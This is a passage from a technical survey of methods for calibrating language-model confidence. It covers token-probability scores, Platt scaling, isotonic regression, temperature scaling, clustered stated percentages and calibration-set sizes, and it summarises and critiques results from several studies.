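The product ranks the short wrong answer above the long correct one because the short answer has fewer probabilities to multiply. Both means correct this, but they rank the faulty code highest because the high probabilities of 29 easy tokens offset the low probability of the one that mattered. The minimum ranks all three answers correctly. But it can be low even for a correct answer, because a token can have a low probability when several wordings would have been equally good, and a long answer has more chances to contain such a token.

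The choice of which tokens to score matters more when a model reasons before answering. Suppose it writes 300 tokens of reasoning, each with probability 0.98, and then a one-token answer. The geometric mean of the whole text is 0.980 if the answer has a probability of 0.95 and 0.978 if it has a probability of 0.55, so the score barely changes even though the answer is much less certain. Scoring only the answer token avoids this problem, but the preceding reasoning often already determines the answer, so the token's probability may be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made confidence less useful for deciding which TruthfulQA questions a model should decline.

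The text before the answer also has to stay fixed, because the context changes Kim and Kang tested altered the ranking of the answers as well as their calibration. Most of the effect came from changes to the instruction.

### Scores that crowd near 1

Preference tuning pushes token probabilities towards certainty, and averaging them over the answer raises the confidence score further. Most tokens in a sentence or a line of code are easy to predict from the ones before, so their probabilities are close to 1 even when the answer is wrong.

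A sigmoid of the raw probability fits such scores badly. Suppose a calibration set has three groups of equal size, with scores of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 and accuracies of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85. The best fits with and without the logit step are:

| Raw score | Accuracy | Sigmoid of the raw score | Sigmoid of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

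The raw scores 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal, so the curve has to give them almost the same output. But 0.99 leaves ten times as much probability for other answers as 0.999 does. The logit turns this ratio into a distance, which puts the three groups about equally far apart.

Zellinger and Thomson used a similar transformation for multiple-choice questions, $\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the model's preferred option. It differs from the logit by only $\ln p$, which is nearly zero when $p$ is near 1. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Y" as $p$. This probability can be near 0 as well as near 1, so they stretched both ends:

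$$t(p)=\begin{cases}\ln\frac{1}{1-p}-\ln 2 & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\\[2pt] \ln 2-\ln\frac{1}{p} & \text{if } p<0.5.\end{cases}$$

(Their printed formula lacks the $-\ln 2$ in the upper line. This is probably a slip, because they describe the function as symmetric and without that term it jumps at 0.5.)

To test the multiple-choice version, they drew 50 questions at random from the MMLU validation set, fitted a logistic regression to the model's answers, and evaluated it on the other 1,480. They repeated this 100 times for each of four Llama 3 models and 500 times for a fifth, the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. With the transformation, ECE fell from 0.111 to 0.066 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.117 to 0.072 for the 3-billion one. When the regression predicted that the smallest model was right, the model was right 79.8% of the time with the transformation and 67.1% without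 it. These two percentages are almost the same for all five models, which is odd because a 405-billion-parameter model should answer far more MMLU questions correctly than a 1-billion one. The results are therefore better evidence that the transformation helps than of how much it helps.

*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) reports a smaller gain from a broader test. Its transformations reduced ECE by 28.2% on average across ten models and six benchmarks. The paper also found that stretching cannot separate answers with identical probabilities. GPT-4o Mini gave its preferred option a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the MMLU validation questions, which may be due to rounding in the hardware-saving versions of models that providers run.

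The plain logarithm is a different matter, although papers sometimes treat it as equivalent to the logit:

| Raw score $p$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln p$ | -4.61 | -0.69 | -0.11 | -0.01 | -0.001 |
| $\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ | -4.60 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 |

The logarithm spreads out scores near 0 and leaves scores near 1 bunched together. It therefore suits the product of token probabilities over a long answer, which can be tiny, but helps little when the score is their mean.

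### Platt scaling on generated code

Code is useful for studying calibration because a computer can check it by running tests. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen2. The models completed 1,988 lines from real Python projects (the DyPyBench dataset), wrote functions for 164 HumanEval and 880 MBPP problems, and repaired single-line bugs from Defects4J (120) and ManySStuBs4J (3,000). The researchers compared the product of the token probabilities, which they call total probability, with their arithmetic mean. They also tried stated confidence and the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its code was correct.

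They fitted Platt scaling to the logarithm of each score on four fifths of the data and applied it to the remaining fifth, rotating until every answer had a recalibrated score. They judged the results mainly by *skill score*, which compares the Brier score with that of a forecaster who gives every answer the average accuracy:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\text{Brier score of the average accuracy}}.$$

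A skill of 0 means that the score adds nothing to the average, and 1 is perfect. The German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. The results for GPT-3.5, with tests deciding correctness, were:

| Task | Score | Raw ECE | Raw skill | Skill after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Product | 0.15 | -0.03 | +0.07 |
| Line completion | Mean | 0.46 | -0.87 | +0.08 |
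| HumanEval | Product | 0.63 | -1.70 | +0.15 |
| HumanEval | Mean | 0.23 | -0.18 | -0.02 |
| MBPP | Product | 0.71 | -2.50 | +0.07 |
| MBPP | Mean | 0.14 | -0.09 | 0.00 |

On HumanEval with GPT-3.5, the product of the token probabilities had far worse raw calibration than their mean, but it became the better score after Platt scaling. GPT-3.5 solved 64.6% of the problems, while the product over a whole function is nearly always close to zero, which explains its ECE of 0.63. The product still ranked the functions well, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.61 for the mean, and Platt scaling corrected the level while keeping the ranking. With Codex, however, the mean did better on both sets of functions, so the product isn't the better choice in general. Spiess and colleagues also tried the geometric mean and found small but consistent improvements in Brier score and skill.

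Platt scaling reduced the average ECE across all models, tasks and scores from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of this improvement does not make the confidence more useful, because Platt scaling gives every answer a confidence close to the average accuracy when a score contains little information about correctness. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse", and they left out the ECE wherever skill was below 0.05. The problem was worst for bug repair, where neither the product nor the mean reached a skill above 0.03 for GPT-3.5 on either collection of bugs.

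For line completion, marked examples also helped when included in the prompt. The experimenters showed GPT-3.5 five similar earlier completions, each with its outcome, before asking whether the new one was correct. The skill of its "True" probability was 0.08 before Platt scaling and 0.15 after, about twice that of the best score computed from the code's own tokens.

### Finer-grained scores for code revision

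Calibration might have failed on bug repair because a repair changes only a few tokens and copies the rest. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, using 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The three tasks were fixing 777 ordinary bugs, fixing 1,041 security vulnerabilities, and revising 900 pieces of code in response to a reviewer's comment. Each task had a separate calibration set of 1,600 to 1,900 examples.

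They used three definitions of correctness. *Exact match* requires the output to match the reference solution, ignoring spaces. *Edit progress* counts a revision as correct if it is closer to the reference than the original code was. *Checks passed*, available only for vulnerabilities, requires that an automatic code checker no longer raises the original warning and raises no new one.

Besides the geometric and arithmetic means, they tried three scores that concentrate on uncertain tokens:

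- The minimum token probability.
- The mean of the $K$ lowest probabilities. An algorithm sorts the tokens by probability and sets $K$ where the curve levels off, so $K$ varies between answers.
- A version of that mean that selects tokens by their uncertainty multiplied by a weight. The weight is larger for tokens that the model's attention mechanism drew on more when it wrote the rest of the code.

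The minimum did best overall. On ordinary bugs, it had the lowest Brier score for every model after Platt scaling. For example, with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and exact match, its Brier score was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the arithmetic mean. The mean had the better ECE (0.02 against 0.05), but its outputs fell into only two of ten equal-width bins, while the minimum's fell into eight. For five of the 14 models, all the arithmetic mean's outputs fell into one bin.

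This matters to a developer who wants to see only revisions above a chosen confidence. With CodeLlama 70B and exact match on ordinary bugs, no revision had a recalibrated confidence above 0.44 when the score was one of the two means, so a higher threshold would have hidden them all. With the finer-grained scores and the cluster-specific maps described below, thresholds up to 0.73 were usable.

The comparison is less clean than it looks, because Lin, Liu and colleagues put the raw probability into the sigmoid, with no logit step, and penalised large slopes. For most models, the means of correct and wrong revisions differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. Turning a difference of 0.02 into 20 points of accuracy requires a slope of about 40. A common default penalty, half the squared slope, would add 800 to the loss. Predicting an average accuracy of 40% for every one of the 1,917 answers gives a total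 log loss of only about 1,300, so the fitted curve would be much flatter.

The code-review task suggests that this happened. The two means ranked revisions better than the finer-grained scores did, but had the highest calibration errors after Platt scaling. A logit step might have reduced those errors. On ordinary bugs, the minimum also ranked revisions best, so its advantage there doesn't depend only on the penalty.

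Lin, Liu and colleagues then replaced Platt scaling with other maps, using the minimum token probability and the two best models for each task. These are the results for CodeLlama 70B with exact match:

| Map | ECE, bugs | Brier, bugs | Bins used, bugs | ECE, reviews | Brier, reviews | Bins used, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.04 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Histogram binning | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 6 |
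| Isotonic regression | 0.05 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.18 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 4 |

The three classical maps gave nearly the same results here, and the choice of score made a much larger difference. The experiment did not apply isotonic regression to the two means, which would also have been informative because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores and has no slope to penalise.

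Temperature scaling has no intercept, and the raw scores here are never negative, so all its outputs lie on the same side of 50%. Its good result on reviews is probably luck, because CodeLlama's accuracy there was 51.8%.

### Separate maps for clusters of answers

On code reviews, even the minimum token probability had an ECE between 0.06 and 0.26 after Platt scaling. Lin, Liu and colleagues suspected that one curve could not fit such varied requests, so they fitted several:

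1. An embedding model turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers that represents their content. A second program compresses the list to 20 numbers, and the raw confidence is added to it.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar calibration examples and labels the rest as outliers. With the minimum token probability, it found between 3 and 13 clusters.
3. Each cluster gets its own Platt map.
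4. A new answer uses the map of the cluster that its nearest neighbour belongs to. If that neighbour is an outlier, the answer gets either the output of a single map fitted on all the data or its raw confidence.

With the minimum token probability and edit progress, the separate maps reduced ECE on code reviews for 12 of the 14 models. For CodeLlama 7B, it fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The gains on ordinary bugs were small because a single map already worked well there. Under exact match, one model's ECE on reviews rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

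These gains are probably overstated. The experimenters tried many settings for the clustering algorithm and reported the best, and they appear to have used test answers to choose it. A single Platt map had no such settings to tune. They found that 20% to 40% of the test set was enough to pick good settings, but for the review task this means marking another 180 to 360 answers from the new source. In most of the review experiments, the best setting left outliers with their raw confidence, so part of the improvement came from not applying a map to them.

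### What counts as correct

The same likelihoods can lead to very different maps, depending on the definition of correctness used to label the calibration set. Of Llama 3.1 70B's vulnerability fixes, 9.7% matched the reference exactly, 31.2% made edit progress and 72.9% passed the checks. Platt scaling reproduces the average accuracy of its calibration set, so maps fitted to labels like these would give the same fixes an average confidence of about 10%, 31% or 73%.

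The definition also affects how informative the likelihood is. Spiess and colleagues marked the same line completions in two ways, by running tests and by comparing them with the original line. After Platt scaling of the product, they found:

| Model | Passed tests | Skill for passing tests | Exact matches | Skill for exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.2% | +0.07 | 24.0% | +0.38 |
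| Codex | 33.0% | +0.09 | 23.6% | +0.43 |
| CodeGen2 | 28.8% | +0.08 | 19.7% | +0.41 |

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of one exact string, so it unsurprisingly predicts exact matches much better than working code. About half of GPT-3.5's completions that passed the tests differed from the original line. The tests were also imperfect, and 6.89% of the exact matches failed them because some tests depended on things like network conditions.

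Grading prose often also requires choosing how similar an output must be to a reference to count as correct. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, counted a model's description of a piece of code as correct if its similarity to a human-written one exceeded a threshold. Platt scaling improved calibration for every model and programming language they tried. When they switched to a more lenient threshold, many more summaries counted as correct, so a map fitted under the stricter threshold would have been underconfident under the new one. A language model acting as judge also applies a similarity threshold, but it is implicit in the judge's instructions and can change when someone rewrites them.

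## What happens when a model states only a few round percentages?

A model that may state any whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 values to choose from, but it usually writes 90, 95 or 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured this for six models on 1,000 MMLU questions, 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 817 TruthfulQA questions. Their prompt asked for an answer and a whole number, with 0 meaning no confidence at all and 100 meaning absolute certainty. Averaged over the three datasets, the results were:

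| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers | Accuracy at that value | Overall accuracy | Share of top three values | Values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90% | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 92.1% | 17 |
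| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 90.3% | 15 |

At each model's most common stated confidence, accuracy was 10 to 29 percentage points below that confidence but only 1 to 4 points above the model's overall accuracy. A user who sees a confidence of 100% from Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore learns almost nothing about whether that particular answer is correct.

Other studies found the same clustering. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%. Letting it reason first hardly helped. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses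 had a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the correct ones.

Dai and Wang suspect that models give round numbers so often because these are common in training text. When asked for a number between 3 and 38, models answered with a multiple of five 58% to 68% of the time, although only seven of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five. Qwen3-30B also went clearly outside the range in 21.2% of its responses. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment did not vary the training text.

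### How ties limit the ranking

Suppose a fraction $c$ of a model's correct answers and a fraction $w$ of its wrong answers have a confidence of 100%. No correct answer can rank above a wrong answer at 100%. The best it can do is tie, which counts half. Even if every other wrong answer ranks below every correct one,

$$\text{AUROC}\le(1-w)+\frac{wc}{2}.$$

On MMLU, Dai and Wang's figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% for about 67% of its correct answers and 62% of its wrong ones. This limits its AUROC to at most 0.58, and the limits for the other two datasets are 0.63 and 0.64. But the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for the model, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The clustering of stated confidence on a few percentages is a simple count that other groups have confirmed, but the paper's finer comparisons deserve more caution.

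*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that the clustering of stated confidence at the top of the scale is a failure of validity rather than of calibration. On this view, the ranking of answers is already lost when the model writes the number, and no calibration map can restore it.

### What each map does with repeated values

The table shows an invented calibration set of 200 answers, with realistic clustering, and the output of each calibration map. Histogram binning is shown with ten equal-width bins, which include their upper boundaries, and with ten equal-mass bins, which include their lower boundaries. The two Platt columns use different limits for clipping 100%.

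| Stated | Answers | Correct | One bin per value | Equal width | Equal mass | Isotonic | Platt, clipped at 99% | Platt, clipped at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 85% | 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 45 | 31 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
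| 95% | 90 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 48 | 42 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Repeated percentages make equal-mass bins hard to form. Ten bins should hold 20 answers each, but in the sorted list, three of the nine boundaries between bins fall on 90%, four on 95% and two on 100%. A program that deletes duplicate boundaries is left with four bins of 17, 45, 90 and 48 answers if each bin includes its lower boundary. If each bin includes its upper boundary instead, only three bins remain, and the output for 85% changes from 0.53 to 0.65. A program that cuts the sorted list by position spreads the answers at 95% over five bins, and the order of the rows in the file determines which of them share a bin.

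Equal-width bins put 95% and 100% in the same bin, although accuracy differs by 7.5 points between them. If each bin includes its lower boundary instead of its upper one, 90% falls in that bin too. The bin then holds 183 of the 200 answers, and histogram binning gives them all a confidence of 0.79.

The simplest remedy for histogram binning is to give each stated value its own bin. It then gives the same results as isotonic regression wherever accuracy already rises with stated confidence. Here the two maps differ only at 70% and 85%, where accuracy falls as stated confidence rises, so isotonic regression merges the two groups.

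Platt scaling fits its curve to only a few distinct confidence values, and the group at 100% strongly influences the slope. When 100% is clipped to 99%, the 48 answers in that group account for about 55% of the information about the slope, measured as their share of the weighted squared distances from the mean log-odds. When it is clipped to 99.99%, they account for 82%. The curve then fits the top group well but the other groups worse, and the output for 62% rises from 0.45 to 0.66.

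The choice of calibration map matters less when a model states fewer distinct confidence values. If it states only two, Platt scaling can match the accuracy at each value exactly, because it has two parameters. It then gives the same outputs as histogram binning with one bin per value, apart from any softening of the targets. If the model states only one value, every sufficiently flexible map returns the average accuracy.

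Rare values remain a problem for the step maps. In the example, two wrong answers at 62% are enough to make the output there 0. Values this rare are common in practice. Only 7.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers fell outside its top three values, and those answers were spread over 14 other values. In a calibration set of 200, that is about one answer per value. A program can merge rare values with their neighbours or pull their accuracies towards the overall accuracy, but the output for a rare value then depends mostly on answers given at other values.

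Some values will not occur in the calibration set. If the model in the example later states 98%, histogram binning with one bin per value has no output for it, while Platt scaling returns 0.86 or 0.77, depending on the clipping limit.

### Eleven small models with 200 marked answers each

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compares three maps on the stated confidence of eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA. For each model and task, Shen fitted the maps on 200 questions and tested them on the rest, which numbered 1,271 for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA.

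Shen also found that the correct option always came first in the version of TruthfulQA used for the study. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, so Shen shuffled the options before testing.

These are six of the 22 results:

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC | Raw ECE | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
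| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.283 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.519 | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.055 |
| Gemma 3 12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.640 | 0.262 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.033 |

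Over all 22 combinations, the average ECE was 0.343 for the raw confidences, 0.122 after temperature scaling, 0.055 after Platt scaling and 0.051 after isotonic regression. Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved every combination except Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, although the paper says they improved all of them. That model was already well calibrated on ARC, and all three methods made its calibration slightly worse.

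The low ECEs don't mean the confidences became informative. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination, whether the model answered a quarter or nine tenths of the questions correctly. AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655, and at the lower end a calibration map can do little more than return the average accuracy.

Isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. When 200 answers are spread over 20 values, many values have only one or two answers, so their measured accuracy can only be 0, ½ or 1. Accuracy is then often lower at one confidence level than at the level below it, and the algorithm merges such levels. Platt scaling kept every level because the fitted slope was positive in all 22 cases.

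Shen chose Platt scaling for the rest of the study, partly for this reason. But extra levels are useful only if their order carries information. For a model with an AUROC near 0.5, Platt scaling preserves a nearly random order, and isotonic regression loses little by discarding it. The loss matters more for a model such as Qwen2.5 14B, whose stated confidence partly distinguishes correct from wrong answers.

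### Why temperature scaling fails and an intercept helps

Temperature scaling did badly on the smallest models, and Shen proves that no temperature could have calibrated them. Suppose every stated confidence $s_i$ is above ½ and the model's accuracy is below ½. The log-odds of each confidence are positive and stay positive when divided by any $T>0$. Every output $c_i$ is therefore above ½, so the average output $\bar c$ is also above ½ and exceeds the accuracy.

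Because ECE adds up the absolute gaps of all bins, it cannot be smaller than the overall gap between accuracy and average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\ge\;\big|\mathrm{acc}-\bar c\,\big|\;>\;\tfrac12-\mathrm{acc}.$$

Qwen2.5 0.5B has an accuracy of 22.4% on TruthfulQA, so its ECE must stay above 0.276. Shen's search stopped at the highest temperature it allowed, 100, with an ECE of 0.283. Eight of the 22 combinations reached that maximum. Shen reports that all eight ended within one percentage point of the bound, but the published figures show this for only five. The other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it, probably because a temperature of 100 still leaves some very high confidences noticeably above ½.

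Platt scaling avoids this limit because it has an intercept. Its output is ½ where $a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(s)+b=0$, or $\operatorname{logit}(s)=-b/a$. Without an intercept, that point is always at a stated confidence of 50%. A negative intercept moves it up. With $a=0.2$ and $b=-1.44$, for example, the point is at about 99.9%, and stated confidences of 80%, 95% and 99% become 0.24, 0.30 and 0.37. The average output can therefore match an accuracy below ½. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, the test ECE was 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.030 with Platt scaling.

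### What ties cost when someone sets a threshold

Many applications accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. When many answers have the same confidence, the application can only accept or reject them all together.

In Merdjanovska and colleagues' film review example, rejecting the 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's labels with the lowest confidence left the rest 97.9% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy would have to use the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7% of the labels and left the rest 98.7% accurate. This removed another 140 labels, of which about 133 were correct.

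A user could get around this by accepting a random part of the tied group. Accepting about 116 of those 140 labels at random would give an expected accuracy of 98% with only about 26% rejected. But random selection treats answers with identical scores differently for no reason, which would be hard to defend in medicine or law.

Some evaluations hide the drawbacks of tied confidence scores. One common measure is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected. Joining the few available points with straight lines credits the method with thresholds that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend a step curve instead. In their comparison of five confidence scores for Qwen3-32B, agreement among four sampled labels ranked first with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

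In Shen's results, a threshold applied after recalibration left Qwen2.5 14B answering only 43.6% of the TruthfulQA test questions, with an error rate of 14.2%, compared with 21.5% on the full test set. Shen chose the threshold on the calibration set so that, with 95% certainty, at most 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Platt scaling turned a stated 100% into 0.94 and a stated 90% into 0.696, just below the threshold of 0.702, so every answer at 90% went to a person. Part of the reduction in questions answered came from the safety margin that a guarantee based on 200 answers requires. Coarse confidences add to the reduction, because all answers with the same stated confidence must be accepted or rejected together.

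### Asking for confidence on another scale

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Dai and Wang tried scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and found that 0 to 20 did best. On MMLU, the share of GPT-5.2's confidences that were multiples of five fell from 94.2% to 61.3%. ECE averaged over the three datasets fell by 0.02 to 0.04 for all six models.

The experimenters' main measure was a ratio from psychology, meta-$d'/d'$. Meta-$d'$ measures how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from their wrong ones, and $d'$ measures how well the person does the task. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information available for the task. Across seven models (the six above and Llama 3 8B), the ratio averaged 0.82 on the 0–20 scale and 0.76 on the 0–100 scale. The 0–20 scale kept its advantage when the experimenters added randomness to the outputs of two models, and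 when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.2.

There are two reasons for caution. The paper's formulas compute both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from confidence and correctness, so it is unclear whether their ratio removes the effect of task difficulty as intended. And the improvement in ECE depends heavily on the bins used to measure it:

| Model on MMLU | Bins | ECE, 0 to 100 | ECE, 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
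| GPT-5.2 | Equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal mass | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Equal mass | 0.078 | 0.075 |

The gain almost disappears with equal-mass bins. A lower raw ECE would matter little anyway to someone who plans to fit a calibration map. It matters more whether the new scale better separates correct from wrong answers, but the paper does not report AUROC for the alternative scales. Someone already collecting a calibration set can test the 0 to 20 scale with little extra effort, but the evidence is too weak to assume that it will help.

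Other changes of scale have done less well. Raising the lower end to 60 made the ratio worse for every model in Dai and Wang's study, because the models kept stating numbers near 100. With a scale from 0 to 9, Qwen3-32B used seven values on the film reviews, mostly 8 and 9, and its average AUARC over four tasks barely changed (0.716 instead of 0.713). Very coarse scales also hurt models trained to state calibrated confidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with such training, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC on mathematics of 0.74 with the choices "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with a scale from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities to two decimal places.

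Asking for more decimals can spread the values out. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the probabilities that a film review was positive and that it was negative. Without further instructions, it mostly used the eleven values from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Asking for two decimals allowed a finer choice of thresholds but did not improve calibration. The ECE after temperature scaling was 0.018 with two decimals, compared with 0.010 with one.

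Their paper also warns against passing a model's stated probabilities for each option directly to standard temperature scaling code, which expects logits and applies the softmax function to turn them into probabilities. The softmax turns stated probabilities of 100% and 0% into 73% and 27% even before the temperature is adjusted. An overconfident model then looks underconfident, and in one test the fitted temperature was 0.31 when it should have been above 1. Taking the logarithm of each stated probability before applying the softmax solves the problem. With two options, this is the same as the logit step in Platt scaling.

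### Repeated statements and token probabilities

Averaging several statements gives finer scores. If a model states 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% in four separate runs, the average is 95%, but four multiples of five can also average to 93.75% or 96.25%. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested this along with other remedies. Their averages for Qwen3-32B over four classification tasks were:

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Share of five commonest values | Cost |
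|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 93% | 2.3 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.678 | 0.238 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Expected value from digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1% | 1.7 |

Averaging improved the ranking a little but used four times as many tokens as a single statement. Asking for the two most likely labels, each with a confidence, improved AUROC more and used far fewer tokens, although the values remained just as clustered, so a finer score is not necessarily better. The averages and the expected values had about the same ECE as the single statements, so they would still need a calibration map.

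The expected value in the last row uses the probabilities behind the number that the model writes. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits. The method replaces each digit with its average under those probabilities:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\cdot P(\text{tens digit}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\cdot P(\text{units digit}=d).$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.80, 8 with 0.15 and 7 with 0.05, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7, 8 with 0.2 and 0 with 0.1. The formula gives $87.5+5.1=92.6$ instead of 95. It treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation because the model chooses the units digit after seeing the tens digit. The formula also cannot represent 100. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the probability of starting "100" counts towards a tens digit of 1, which lowers the score when it should raise it.

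Models that write each number as a single token avoid both problems. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state better confidence, takes the logits $f_0,\dots,f_{100}$ of the tokens for 0 to 100 and converts them into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{100}\exp(f_j)}.$$

The expected confidence is then $\sum_i \frac{i}{100}q_i$, with 100 included like any other value.

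On the four classification tasks, the digit method produced between 630 and 2,227 distinct values, while the stated confidences had at most 12. On the film reviews, the digit method let a user reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels, clearly fewer than the 39.7% required by the thresholds available with stated confidences. But this was no better than breaking ties among the stated confidences at random, which would require rejecting 26%. At that point in the ranking, the finer order apparently added little information about which labels were correct.

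Token probabilities can also be nearly as one-sided as the stated number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on a numeric scale where 5 meant certain. In situations where the model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 80% of the time, compared with 14% when it used words instead of numbers. Even in those situations, the token "5" received most of the probability on average. A calibration map could stretch such a narrow range of scores, but this helps only if the small differences between them reflect correctness. The method also can't be used with the many commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

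Developers who can retrain a model can also teach it to state a wider range of confidences. In their 2026 study of reasoning models, Wang and colleagues added a fine-tuning stage before training Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence. They sampled 50 responses per question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then selected equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low and middling confidences appeared in the training data as often as high ones. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the extra stage raised the final model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 and reduced its ECE from 0.14 to 0.09.

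## How many marked answers does each map need?

Histogram binning outputs the measured accuracy of each bin, so the number of answers it needs depends on how precisely a sample can measure an accuracy. If the true accuracy in a bin is $p$ and the bin contains $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With an accuracy of 70% and 20 answers, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 90%. A margin of 5 points takes $1.96^2\times0.21/0.05^2\approx320$ answers, and that is for one bin:

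| 95% margin at 70% accuracy | One bin | Five bins | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 points | 81 | 400 | 810 |
| 5 points | 320 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

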